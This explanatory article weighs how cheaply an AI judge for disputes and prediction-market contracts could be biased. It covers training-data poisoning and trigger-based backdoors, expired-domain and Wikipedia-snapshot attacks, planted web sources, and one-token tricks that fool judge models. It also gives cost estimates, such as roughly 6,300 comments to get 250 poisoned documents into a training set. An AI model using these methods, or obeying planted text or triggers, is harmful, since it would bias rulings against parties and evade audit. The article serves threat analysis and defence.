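# How Cheaply an AI Judge Can Be Biased Through Its Training Data

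## AI models as judges and the case for trusting them

An AI judge is a language model that decides who wins a dispute, bet or comparison. AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, a few betting platforms use them to settle contracts, and the American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator. In each case, someone gains or loses from the ruling and may have a reason to bias it.

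A language model can't take a bribe, but its habits of judgment come from text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can write. An adversary, meaning anyone who tries to make the judge favour a side for reasons unrelated to the merits, could therefore start long before a case exists, by putting text where the model's developer will collect it. Advocates of AI judges tend to regard this as too expensive and too unreliable to worry about. Whether they are right depends on quantities that researchers have only recently begun to measure.

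### What the judge receives and what it returns

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the set of items to judge. The model returns a score for one item, a preference between two, or a ranking of three or more. C is the context, such as instructions, criteria and worked examples. R is the outcome, and θ stands for the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it responds.

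In a contract dispute, X would contain the two sides' submissions, and C would contain the contract, the procedural rules and the evidence. In the simpler case of a betting contract, nobody files submissions. The model gets a question, the rules for settling it and whatever reports a search engine returns, and its yes-or-no answer decides who gets the money.

The parties can usually read X and C and object to what they find there, such as a forged receipt, but they can't do the same with the weights θ. A party who suspects the weights has no specific evidence to point to. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction between attacks at the time of use, which work through the input, and attacks at the time of training, which work through the weights.

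### Who controls the text

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a model into stages, and different people control the text at each one.

Developers collect and clean text from across the internet, then use it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. No single party controls the text used in pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trace how a web page enters a training set. The site's owner determines whether outsiders can post on the page, the operator of a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) determines what gets copied, and the developer's filters determine what stays. An outsider controls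 none of these steps but can post large amounts of text on the many sites that publish what strangers write.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers train the model on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward answers that pass a program's check. The text comes from the developer's staff and contractors and, increasingly, from other models. The general public has much less opportunity to add text here than in pretraining.

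Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as past rulings. Developers do it during post-training, but an arbitration body that wanted a specialised judge could also do it, using examples it picked itself. Lawyers and parties with their own interests will have written much of the text in the old case files.

Retrieval happens after all training has ended. When the judge makes a ruling, the system searches for documents and adds them to C without changing the weights. The people who run the search engine and those who own or can edit the sources control this step.

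Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data in order to change its later behaviour. An insurer that expects thousands of claims disputes before the same AI judge could try to spread text that makes the model slightly more favourable to it in every case. Or it could try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. If the trigger is an odd turn of phrase in the insurer's standard policy, the judge rules for the insurer whenever that policy is in the file. Testers who don't know the phrase would probably miss the bias, because the judge rules normally in the cases they are likely to try.

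### Hall's proposal

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z, made the case for AI judges in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (January 2026). On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, and somebody has to decide whether it did. Polymarket, one of the largest, accepts a proposed outcome unless someone stakes money on a challenge. Disputed outcomes can go to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA, and large holders may have bet on the contract they are deciding. A contract on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit drew over $200 million in bets. It initially settled as "yes", but the token holders changed it to "no". *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process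 is open to manipulation.

Hall would replace the vote with a model, as follows.

1. The creator of a contract writes the rules for settling it and names an exact model, down to the dated version, and an exact prompt.
2. A cryptographic commitment puts this specification on a blockchain, so that nobody can swap the model or the prompt later without others noticing.
3. Traders inspect the model, the prompt and the sources the model may consult. If they don't like the setup, they don't trade.
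4. When the time comes to settle, the named model runs with the named prompt, consults the sources and produces a judgment.
5. That judgment decides who is paid.

Hall calls such a judge neutral because it has no money on the outcome, owns no tokens and can't take a bribe. It may still have biases, but in Hall's view these belong to the model and don't come from people with a stake in the outcome making decisions case by case. Traders can learn a model's habits and adjust their prices: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable."

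If poisoning works, this argument fails, because the bias then comes from an interested person, and where there is a backdoor, only that person can predict it. Hall concedes that an adversary with enough resources could try to influence a model's training data, but argues that the adversary would have to act far in advance of the contract, at significant cost and with an uncertain payoff, which is "a much higher bar than bribing a committee member." Hall does not estimate the cost or the odds.

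Gensyn, a company with a16z crypto among its backers, already runs a system close to this design, a betting platform called Delphi that launched in April 2026. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, the creator of a market picks a model from a curated list and fills in a prompt template, and nobody, including Gensyn, can rewrite the contract after launch. Creators can also choose a slower option in which an open-source model produces a receipt that lets anyone rerun the ruling and check it.

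That route answers an objection that Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* raises against Hall. The same model with the same prompt can give different answers, because graphics chips finish their parallel calculations in a varying order and the resulting tiny differences compound. A losing trader could therefore rerun the judge and get the opposite ruling. Reproducible runs fix this but don't protect against poisoning, because a poisoned model returns the same biased ruling on every rerun.

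### Four claims to test

The belief that nobody can steer an AI judge through its training data is really several claims, and they could fail separately.

1. *A large training set dilutes poison.* This holds if what matters is the poison rate, poisoned text as a share of all training text, because the adversary must then write more as training sets grow. If what matters is the number of poisoned documents, growth gives no protection, and in a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.
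2. *Reaching the training data is expensive.* That depends on the price of placing one piece of text and on the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in a finished training set.
3. *The effect is uncertain.* An adversary may place text and get nothing for it. But in Hall's design the model exists before the contract does, so the adversary can run it, see whether the poison took, and only then put money down.
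4. *Fixed weights protect the parties.* Locking the model stops anyone from changing it after the commitment. It does nothing about changes made earlier, and it gets in the way of repair: if someone discovers a backdoor while a contract is open, the contract still names the poisoned model. Hall would leave people to decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer, but a bias in close cases won't look obviously wrong.

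Hall also wants platforms to converge on a few standard pairs of model and prompt so that traders can compare contracts more easily. But the more contracts rely on one model, the more an adversary gains by biasing it, a risk Hall doesn't discuss.

### How accurately models rule when nobody interferes

Any planted bias has to show up against the judge's ordinary errors, so the evaluator needs to know how common those are.

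Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and that had since reached a final outcome. The models had web access but were told to use only information from before the UMA decision. Each model ran three times per market, and the majority answer was taken. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 89.6% of markets, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4% and a search version of GPT-4o in 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer on all three runs in 96% of markets, but GPT-4o did so in only 64%, so the worry that a rerun could change the answer is serious for GPT-4o and minor for Qwen Max.

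These figures measure agreement with UMA, whose critics say its votes produce wrong results. The best model disagreed with the official result in 27 markets, and either could have been right. The time limit also seems to have been only an instruction in the prompt, so a model that found later coverage could have read the answer.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, used outcomes with a firmer basis: 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, a regulated US market whose own staff check results against official sources. Most of these questions were never in dispute, so they should be easier. Kota gave three models (GPT-5 Nano, which some of the tables call GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) the same packet of up to ten dated sources per question. Singly they were right 81% to 82% of the time. A vote weighted by the models'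 stated confidence reached 83.4%. For comparison, answering "no" to everything would have scored 59%. Accuracy varied a great deal with the subject:

| Category | Questions | Weighted vote correct | At least one model dissents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 24.4% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 18.6% |
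| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 20.0% |

*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, from the blockchain company Chainlink, describes an earlier test on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each with over $100,000 in trading. According to Kota, the AI system got 89.3% right overall, 99.7% on sports and about 84% on politics, though Chainlink didn't screen out events that might have been in the model's training data.

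Voting helped so little because the models tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time, but Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong. This overlap suggests that a panel of models may not reliably outvote a poisoned member, since models that share ordinary errors may have learned them from the same text.

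Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again, and accuracy was 76%. Kota attributes the seven-point gap to confidently wrong models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The counts don't really support this, because the models changed an answer only 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better. Nearly all of the gap must have been there before the debate started.

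The most useful result in practice is that when all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions. When the models split, the majority was right 58% of the time. A platform could let models settle the unanimous, high-confidence cases and send the rest to people. All the models in these two studies are well behind the best of late 2026, so a current judge would probably do better.

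Better models still differ in whom they favour. Three members of Kleros had two AI judges rule on 99 real customer complaints against a Latin American crypto exchange. Kleros sells rulings by crowdsourced human jurors, so it has a stake in the comparison. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, reports that ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. When the Kleros members tried the next version of Claude, eleven rulings changed, ten in the exchange's favour, and the exchange's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. As far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned either version. The newer one held customers to a stricter burden of proof. An evaluator who saw only the win rates could not have distinguished this shift from a planted bias.

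Bias is also easier to hide where the rules are vague, because a wrong ruling can pass for a reasonable reading. In July 2026 Hall returned to the subject in Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, with a tool that scored 10,000 sets of contract rules for ambiguity. Given one contract that ended in dispute and one that didn't, the tool identified the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a loosely defined question, doubt about which entity counts, and no named source for the answer. Wen and colleagues had tried something similar, and their best accuracy was 57%, little better than chance. But they gave their models twelve examples in a prompt, while Hall's team trained a predictor on past disputes. Hall warns that the scoring model may already have had information about some of the disputes, so the three-in-four result may overstate the tool's accuracy.

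### Weighing the gain against the cost

For someone deciding whether to trust an AI judge with a class of disputes, the comparison to make is a simple one. Let C be what the poisoning costs and p the chance that it works. Let Δ be the preference shift, the change, in percentage points against an unpoisoned model, in how often the judge favours a named party. If that party expects N disputes with an average of V at stake, then, leaving aside the risk of getting caught, poisoning pays when

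p × Δ × N × V > C

Hall's argument is about C and p for one contract at a time. But an adversary pays to poison the training data once and profits across all the cases the model later judges. A shift of two percentage points over 10,000 disputes worth $5,000 each comes to $1 million. No single ruling need look strange, and error rates of 10% or 20% would easily hide the shift. If the left side falls far short of C, the judge's ordinary mistakes are the bigger worry. Otherwise, the evaluator has to audit the judge before relying on it, and overall accuracy is not sensitive enough for that audit.

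## Who gains from a biased ruling, and the ways that leave training alone

An adversary who wants a particular ruling has several ways to get it, and poisoning the training data is the slowest. Whether anyone would choose it depends on how much they would gain from a biased judge and what the faster ways require.

### Pricing the motive

If the poisoning is certain to work, the left side of the earlier inequality reduces to

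expected gain = N × V × Δ

that is, the number of disputes times the average stake times the shift in the adversary's favour. An evaluator can estimate N and V from case records, ideally for the party that appears most often. All three are easy to get wrong.

N counts only the disputes that the biased model decides. Developers replace their models often, and if a model stayed in service for nine months, an insurer with 20,000 disputes a year would bring only 15,000 before it. But text that stays on the web may also enter the next model's training data, and the insurer wouldn't have to pay for it again.

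V is the money that changes hands because of the ruling. In a claims dispute, that is the disputed sum. For a bettor, it is the payout, which can be hundreds of times the price of the bet. News reports usually give the trading volume, which differs from V because it counts a share again each time somebody resells it.

Δ is an average over all the party's disputes, and no plausible bias would change the outcome of most of them. If a fifth of the cases are close and the biased judge flips one close case in ten, Δ is two percentage points. An experiment that used only close cases would give ten points for the same judge. An evaluator therefore has to check how the experimenters chose their cases before using their figure in the formula.

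The insurer also profits from disputes that never reach the judge. People tend to settle a claim for roughly what they expect a judge to award, so customers will accept less once they notice that the insurer usually wins.

### One large bet or thousands of small claims

If a bettor will collect $500,000 when a contract settles as "yes", a bias that raises the chance of "yes" by five percentage points adds $25,000 to the bettor's expected gain. But the bettor must put the text online before the developer trains the model, usually before the contract exists, and so must guess what the contract will be about and which model will settle it. If that guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right and the poisoning has a 1 in 10 chance of working, the expected gain falls to $125. These numbers are only illustrative, but they would have to be far more generous to make the plan attractive. Hall's reply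 that poisoners must act far in advance is strong against this adversary.

Hall's reply is weak when the party is a repeat player, meaning one that expects many disputes over the years. An insurer with 20,000 disputes a year, worth $3,000 each, would gain $1.2 million a year from a shift of two points, or $120,000 after allowing for the same one-in-ten chance of success. It doesn't have to foresee any particular dispute, because it knows its own name, the wording of its policies and the kinds of claims its customers make, and none of these will change much in two years. If the judge goes into use 18 months after the text goes online, the insurer loses only the interest, about 13% of the gain at a rate of 10% a year.

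A bettor can become a repeat player too. On Gensyn's platform Delphi, someone who had poisoned one of the listed models could create markets that name it as the judge, with contracts written to bring out the bias. Having to poison the model far in advance is no obstacle if the adversary also writes the contract. The scheme is limited because other traders must take the opposite side, and they will avoid a creator whose contracts keep settling oddly.

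A bias could also favour a type of party, such as landlords or insurers. N is then very large, but competitors share the gain, so no single company has much reason to pay for the bias, though a trade association might.

What should hold a repeat player back is the risk of exposure. Let q be the chance that someone discovers the poisoning and traces it to the adversary, and L the loss that would follow from overturned rulings, fines and departing customers. With p and C as before, poisoning then pays when

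p × N × V × Δ > C + q × L

If the insurer would lose $50 million on exposure, a 1% chance of exposure (q) means an expected loss of $500,000. That is more than four years of its expected gains, so even free poisoning would be a poor investment for several years. An anonymous bettor has much less to lose. The party with the best motive may therefore also be the easiest to deter, but only if somebody audits the judge, because q is close to zero without audits.

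### What it costs to win a disputed bet today

Whether poisoning is cheap depends on the adversary's alternatives. Prediction markets are the best-documented comparison because Polymarket's trades and votes are visible on public blockchains.

According to Polymarket's documentation, whoever proposes an outcome posts a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Someone who proposed a false outcome would therefore lose the bond only if somebody caught it. UMA, the system that handles these proposals, has moved to accept them only from approved addresses, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes, though anyone can still object.

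If the objections continue, holders of the UMA token vote. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, which they would naturally expect to choose the true answer. Polymarket told Barron's (2026) that these penalties strongly discourage voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever the voter has bet. But the minority is penalised even when it is right, and a few large holders can form a majority by themselves. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that the ten largest wallets hold more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

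Many UMA voters also bet on Polymarket. The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a direct stake in about one dispute in five. Barron's randomly sampled 50 votes from a four-month period and found that in 36 of them, some voters had live bets on the market they were deciding. Those voters all voted the way they had bet. The newspapers may have matched wallets to accounts differently, which would explain part of the gap.

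Voting in line with one's bet doesn't prove dishonesty, since a person who believes the answer is "yes" will bet and vote that way. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicts were too small to matter. He had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets generally meet with suspicion. Chepkova reports that a prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and said the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest."

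This problem is older than crypto. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has happened. a16z crypto notes that critics accuse these committees, too, of opacity and possible conflicts of interest.

Five disputes give an idea of the sums and the outcomes:

| Dispute | Reported trading | Point at issue | Outcome |
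| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine–US mineral deal, March 2025 | $7 million | Whether an apparent agreement counted | "Yes" |
| Zelensky's suit, 2025 | Over $200 million | Whether a jacket was a suit | "No" |
| Myrnohrad, November 2025 | $1.3 million | Whether Russia had taken an intersection | "Yes", on the basis of a false map |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale, June 2026 | About $150 million | Whether a sale counted if the company disclosed it a day after the deadline | "No"; lawsuit filed in July |
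| Iran peace deal, June 2026 | $345 million | Whether an interim agreement was "permanent" | Still in dispute on June 15 |

Astral Codex Ten counts only the dispute over the mineral deal as a real breakdown of the vote. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* describes it as a forerunner of the 2026 disputes. Traders holding "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed for a "yes" based on an agreement that had already fallen apart. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee recommended "no". That was too late to change the vote, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to "yes", which won with 99%. By this account, the scheme required good timing and little money.

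The suit was a different kind of case, because either answer was defensible. Astral Codex Ten recounts that most news organisations had declined to call an earlier Zelensky jacket a suit, and voters had followed them. When the press later began using the word, voters had to choose between their precedent and the current reporting, and they changed sides several times. A planted bias would be hardest to notice in cases like this.

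In the Myrnohrad case, somebody tampered with the evidence the contract depended on, a map of the front line kept by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance just as the bet settled, and the advance then disappeared. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit unauthorised and apologised but, as Responsible Statecraft pointed out, did not mention gambling.

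NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* gives returns of up to 33,000%, so some winners paid about a third of a cent for each dollar they received. It also cites reports that the institute fired the staff member it believed responsible. Nobody has published the total winnings, but Astral Codex Ten guesses from the market's size that they were in the middle six figures.

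The Strategy dispute was about the wording of a contract that asked whether the company Strategy, a large holder of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* reported that Polymarket declined to pay the "yes" side and referred the question to UMA, whose voters chose "no" on June 3.

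Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York on July 3. Their main complaint, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), is that Polymarket added a clarification that in effect required public confirmation of the sale by the deadline. They want the $1 a share that a "yes" would have paid them, and The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports that they also seek triple damages and an injunction. There appears to be no ruling yet. Hall's locked prompt would have prevented a late clarification, but the judge would still have had to decide what the original words meant.

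The largest of the five concerned a US–Iran agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but the agreement was interim. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the decision was up to anonymous token holders, nine of whom had half the voting power.

Famous disputes can make the whole system look worse than it is. Astral Codex Ten argues that a few failures are unsurprising on platforms that settle thousands of markets a month, and Yellow reports that a Polymarket spokeswoman told reporters only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote. Disputes are less rare when measured in money. Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of 230 contested contracts in April 2026 alone, with more than $1 billion in trading. By mid-May,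 there had already been more disputes than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova.

Polymarket's founder has called the process "messy" and promised improvements. The company plans its own token, which might replace UMA's, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. The disputes don't seem to be driving traders away. The Block recorded $10.7 billion of trading on the main platform in June 2026, the highest monthly total until then.

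In known cases, getting a favourable ruling on a single contract has taken anything from a $750 bond to the loss of someone's job. Hall says that a plan to influence a model's training years ahead looks expensive by comparison, but that comparison is with rulings made by human voters. An AI judge would remove the vote but would still rely on the map.

### Planted sources

An AI judge that settles bets has to look things up, and an adversary can write some of what it finds. Hall acknowledges this risk, and a16z crypto says planting stories is expensive in major outlets but potentially feasible in smaller ones. It recommends prompting the judge to draw on many different sources.

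In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a web page could mislead AI tools. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes on an article for a personal website, naming himself the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the result as fact, though Anthropic's Claude did not. A second invented ranking, of traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops, also appeared in Google's AI summaries.

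Planting a page doesn't always work. Germain told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a *Business Insider* reporter published a rival article claiming the hot dog eating title, but the AI tool kept naming Germain. By then, Germain's claim had also appeared in several blog posts and in a BBC article that said it was false. The rival article had to displace an existing answer, but there was none when Germain published. Planted pages are therefore a bigger danger in a dispute about an obscure fact, such as a delivery date in a small town, than in one about a war that hundreds of reporters cover.

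Germain's test is evidence that retrieval is cheap to manipulate, but people have misread such tests as evidence about training. A developer can't collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* points out that chatbots sometimes answer from a live web search, so Germain could change the text the models retrieved without changing their weights. The test doesn't show how much it would cost to get text into training data.

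Companies already use the technique for profit. Germain told Scientific American of a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "what is the best" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies also hide instructions for AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source, which can bias later answers. Google has since explicitly included attempts to manipulate AI answers in its spam policy, but says this only clarifies rules it was already enforcing.

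Search Engine Journal describes a study in which researchers planted user-generated content, such as forum posts, for AI research tools to find, and then tried three defences. Each one either failed to stop the attack or made the results worse for users. Poisoning the live web would have been unethical, so the researchers only measured how often commercial tools relied on user-generated content. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so 12.1% of the time and OpenAI's tool far less.

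A judge can do without some sources that a search tool needs, such as forum posts. Someone looking for a good restaurant wants to hear from ordinary diners, but forum posts add little when a judge is deciding whether a ceasefire has begun. A platform can go further and give the judge a fixed packet of dated documents, as Kota did in testing, so that both sides can see what it read and object.

Naming a single trusted source is riskier, as Myrnohrad showed. In early December 2026, Polymarket had a contract under final review that depends on whether bitcoin moves out of wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous inventor. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), a wallet counts as Satoshi's if the analytics company Arkham labels it that way, and a transaction stops counting if Arkham removes the label. Anyone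 able to change that label could decide the bet, whichever model judged it.

### Manipulative submissions

In a contract dispute or a comparison of answers, the adversary writes part of what the judge reads and can include text that has no bearing on the merits but pushes the model toward a verdict. In their survey of AI judges and security, which covers 45 of the 863 works they screened, Al Masoud and colleagues list a 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues in which inserted text makes a judge select the response the adversary wants.

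In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers gave AI judges answers with no content, some of them just a punctuation mark. The judges had the correct answer and only needed to say whether the submission matched it. They still approved these submissions often enough for the researchers to call the failure widespread, and leading commercial models of 2025 were among those that failed.

The same team retrained judges on cut-off answers marked as wrong. The retrained judges resisted the trick far better and graded ordinary answers about as well as before. Newer models may have improved without this training.

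These results apply only partly to disputes. A grader usually sees one answer, with nobody to object to it, but in an arbitration the other side reads the submission and has good reason to point out a strange passage. Hidden text is a greater concern, because the model may read characters that a person would not see. Converting every submission to plain text and showing both parties exactly what the judge will receive removes most of the advantage of hiding text.

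Repetition also raises the adversary's risk of being caught. If each manipulative submission has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, the chance that at least one has been caught is 63% after 1,000 submissions. After 20,000, the insurer's yearly caseload, discovery is practically certain, and the manipulative text is in the case file under the insurer's name.

### Who would bother with the training data

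A bettor with a single contract would not tamper with the judge's training data, because planting a page for the judge to read is easier. The bettor can write the page in less than an hour, after the contract exists, and address the exact question. Better control of the judge's sources would make planting a page harder, but a bettor who turned to the training data would still have to guess the contract before anyone trains the judge. The bettors to watch are those who also write contracts, since they can fit a contract to a bias they already know about.

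Parties that appear in many cases, such as insurers, have a motive to poison an AI judge's training data. Planted web pages are of little use to an insurer whose disputes depend on private documents, and manipulative submissions become riskier with every case. Poisoned training data would bias rulings across the insurer's whole caseload and leave no trace in any case file.

But many repeat players can choose the judge, which is easier than poisoning it. In the Kleros test, moving to the next version of Claude raised the crypto exchange's share of wins by nine points without any known poisoning. For the insurer with 20,000 disputes of $3,000, nine points would be worth $5.4 million a year, more than four times the gain from the two-point bias. A company that drafts its own arbitration clauses can run past cases through several models and name the one it prefers. Poisoning is attractive mainly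 when someone else, such as a court or an arbitration body, picks the model.

A model's maker can bias it without using the public web, because it controls the later training stages and the weights. It may have an interest in disputes with its own customers, and in evaluations where an AI judge compares its products with a competitor's. Exposure would badly damage a large developer, so a deliberate company policy of bias seems less plausible than one employee acting alone. The institute behind the Ukraine map had no apparent interest in the bet, and one person with editing rights seems to have been enough to alter the map.

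Suppliers of fine-tuning data are also well placed to bias a judge. An arbitration body that trains a judge on past rulings needs a large archive, and the parties with the largest archives are those that go to arbitration often. An insurer that hands over its old cases knows that the developer will use them, so it doesn't have to rely on a crawler finding its text and a filter keeping it.

Money is often a minor motive for states. A government may care how AI models describe a border or a war, whether or not anyone has bet on it. Some already publish propaganda with training data in mind, so also biasing a judge on who controls a town would cost them almost nothing extra. They can also wait years for a result, and a government that already faces sanctions has little to fear from exposure. In the inequality, C and q × L are then both close to zero, so even a small chance of a small shift could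 be worth the effort.

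## Getting text into the training data

An insurer or a government that wants to bias a judge through pretraining first has to get its text into the training set, and most of what people post on the web never reaches one. The smaller the share that gets through, the more an adversary has to write and the more the attempt costs. There is now a rough estimate of that share for comments on public web pages.

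### From a web page to a training set

A crawler first collects text from the web. Commercial AI developers run their own crawlers and don't publish what those crawlers fetch or keep. Many other developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl about once a month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each crawl at roughly 2 billion pages. In a typical open pipeline, each page then goes through four steps.

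1. *Crawling.* The crawler copies the page's code, unless the site blocks it. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it misses anything that a reader's browser would add after the page loads.
2. *Text extraction.* A program discards menus, links and layout and keeps what looks like the main text.
3. *Filtering.* Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language detector removes pages in the wrong language, and a classifier removes pages that score badly for quality.
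4. *Deduplication.* Another program removes copies and near-copies.

These steps mostly treat a page as a unit, regardless of who wrote each part. If a stranger leaves a comment under a recipe and the extraction program keeps it, the filters will accept or reject the comment and the recipe together.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early researchers of data poisoning mostly assumed that the adversary could already change the training set, and studied what damage would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get anything into the training set, and found two ways to do it.

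Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset later will then get the new images. At 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year.

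The researchers bought six domains per dataset, returned an error to every request to avoid poisoning the data, and counted the visitors. Over six months, they could have tampered with more than 800 downloads. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison the datasets and found none.

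The second way was through Wikipedia, which asks developers to download periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The timing was predictable enough that Carlini and colleagues estimated 6.5% of malicious edits to the English edition would end up in a snapshot, with estimates for other languages from about 1% to 25%. Wikipedia's blocks and edit limits would stop anyone trying this on a large scale, but they are less of an obstacle to someone who cares about one article and keeps trying.

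Six of the ten datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a kind of fingerprint that lets downloaders reject a file that has changed, and the most popular download tool can check it. But the check also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million still matched in 2023, and most of the others still online had changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the researchers had published the problem. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots, but the paper reports no change to them.

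Buying domains and editing Wikipedia are not the main concerns for a judge that reads text. Common Crawl stores its own copy of each page, so buying a domain later doesn't change what it has already archived. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind the Olmo models, according to Graf and colleagues, while Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for the dataset.

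### The odds for a public comment

Graf and colleagues therefore looked at posting comments on other people's sites across the rest of the web, which doesn't require buying anything or knowing which pages a developer will use. They estimated the inclusion probability as a product of three terms.

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

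For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced the real comments on archived pages with test text and ran the extraction program, which kept the text 71.9% of the time. The third term is the share of pages that pass three filters. The simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Deduplication removed nothing further. About 5.5% of the planted text therefore got through, slightly below the 7.2% rate for ordinary comments.

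The usual target is 250 included documents, because that number was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The adversary would have to attempt

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which corresponds to inclusion probabilities from 0.25% down to 0.025%. The figure of 190,000 is an average, so an adversary who stopped there would get fewer than 250 pages into the training data about half the time. If each page's inclusion were independent of the others, about 10% more pages would raise the chance of success to about 95%.

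But the 190,000 figure includes every page the adversary looks at, and 96.6% of those have no comments. The adversary has to place only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, comments. At an illustrative price of $1 each, they would cost $6,300, while the insurer in the earlier example could expect to gain $120,000 a year. An adversary who chose pages sensibly would need even fewer comments, since the language filter mostly removes pages that someone writing in English would skip anyway.

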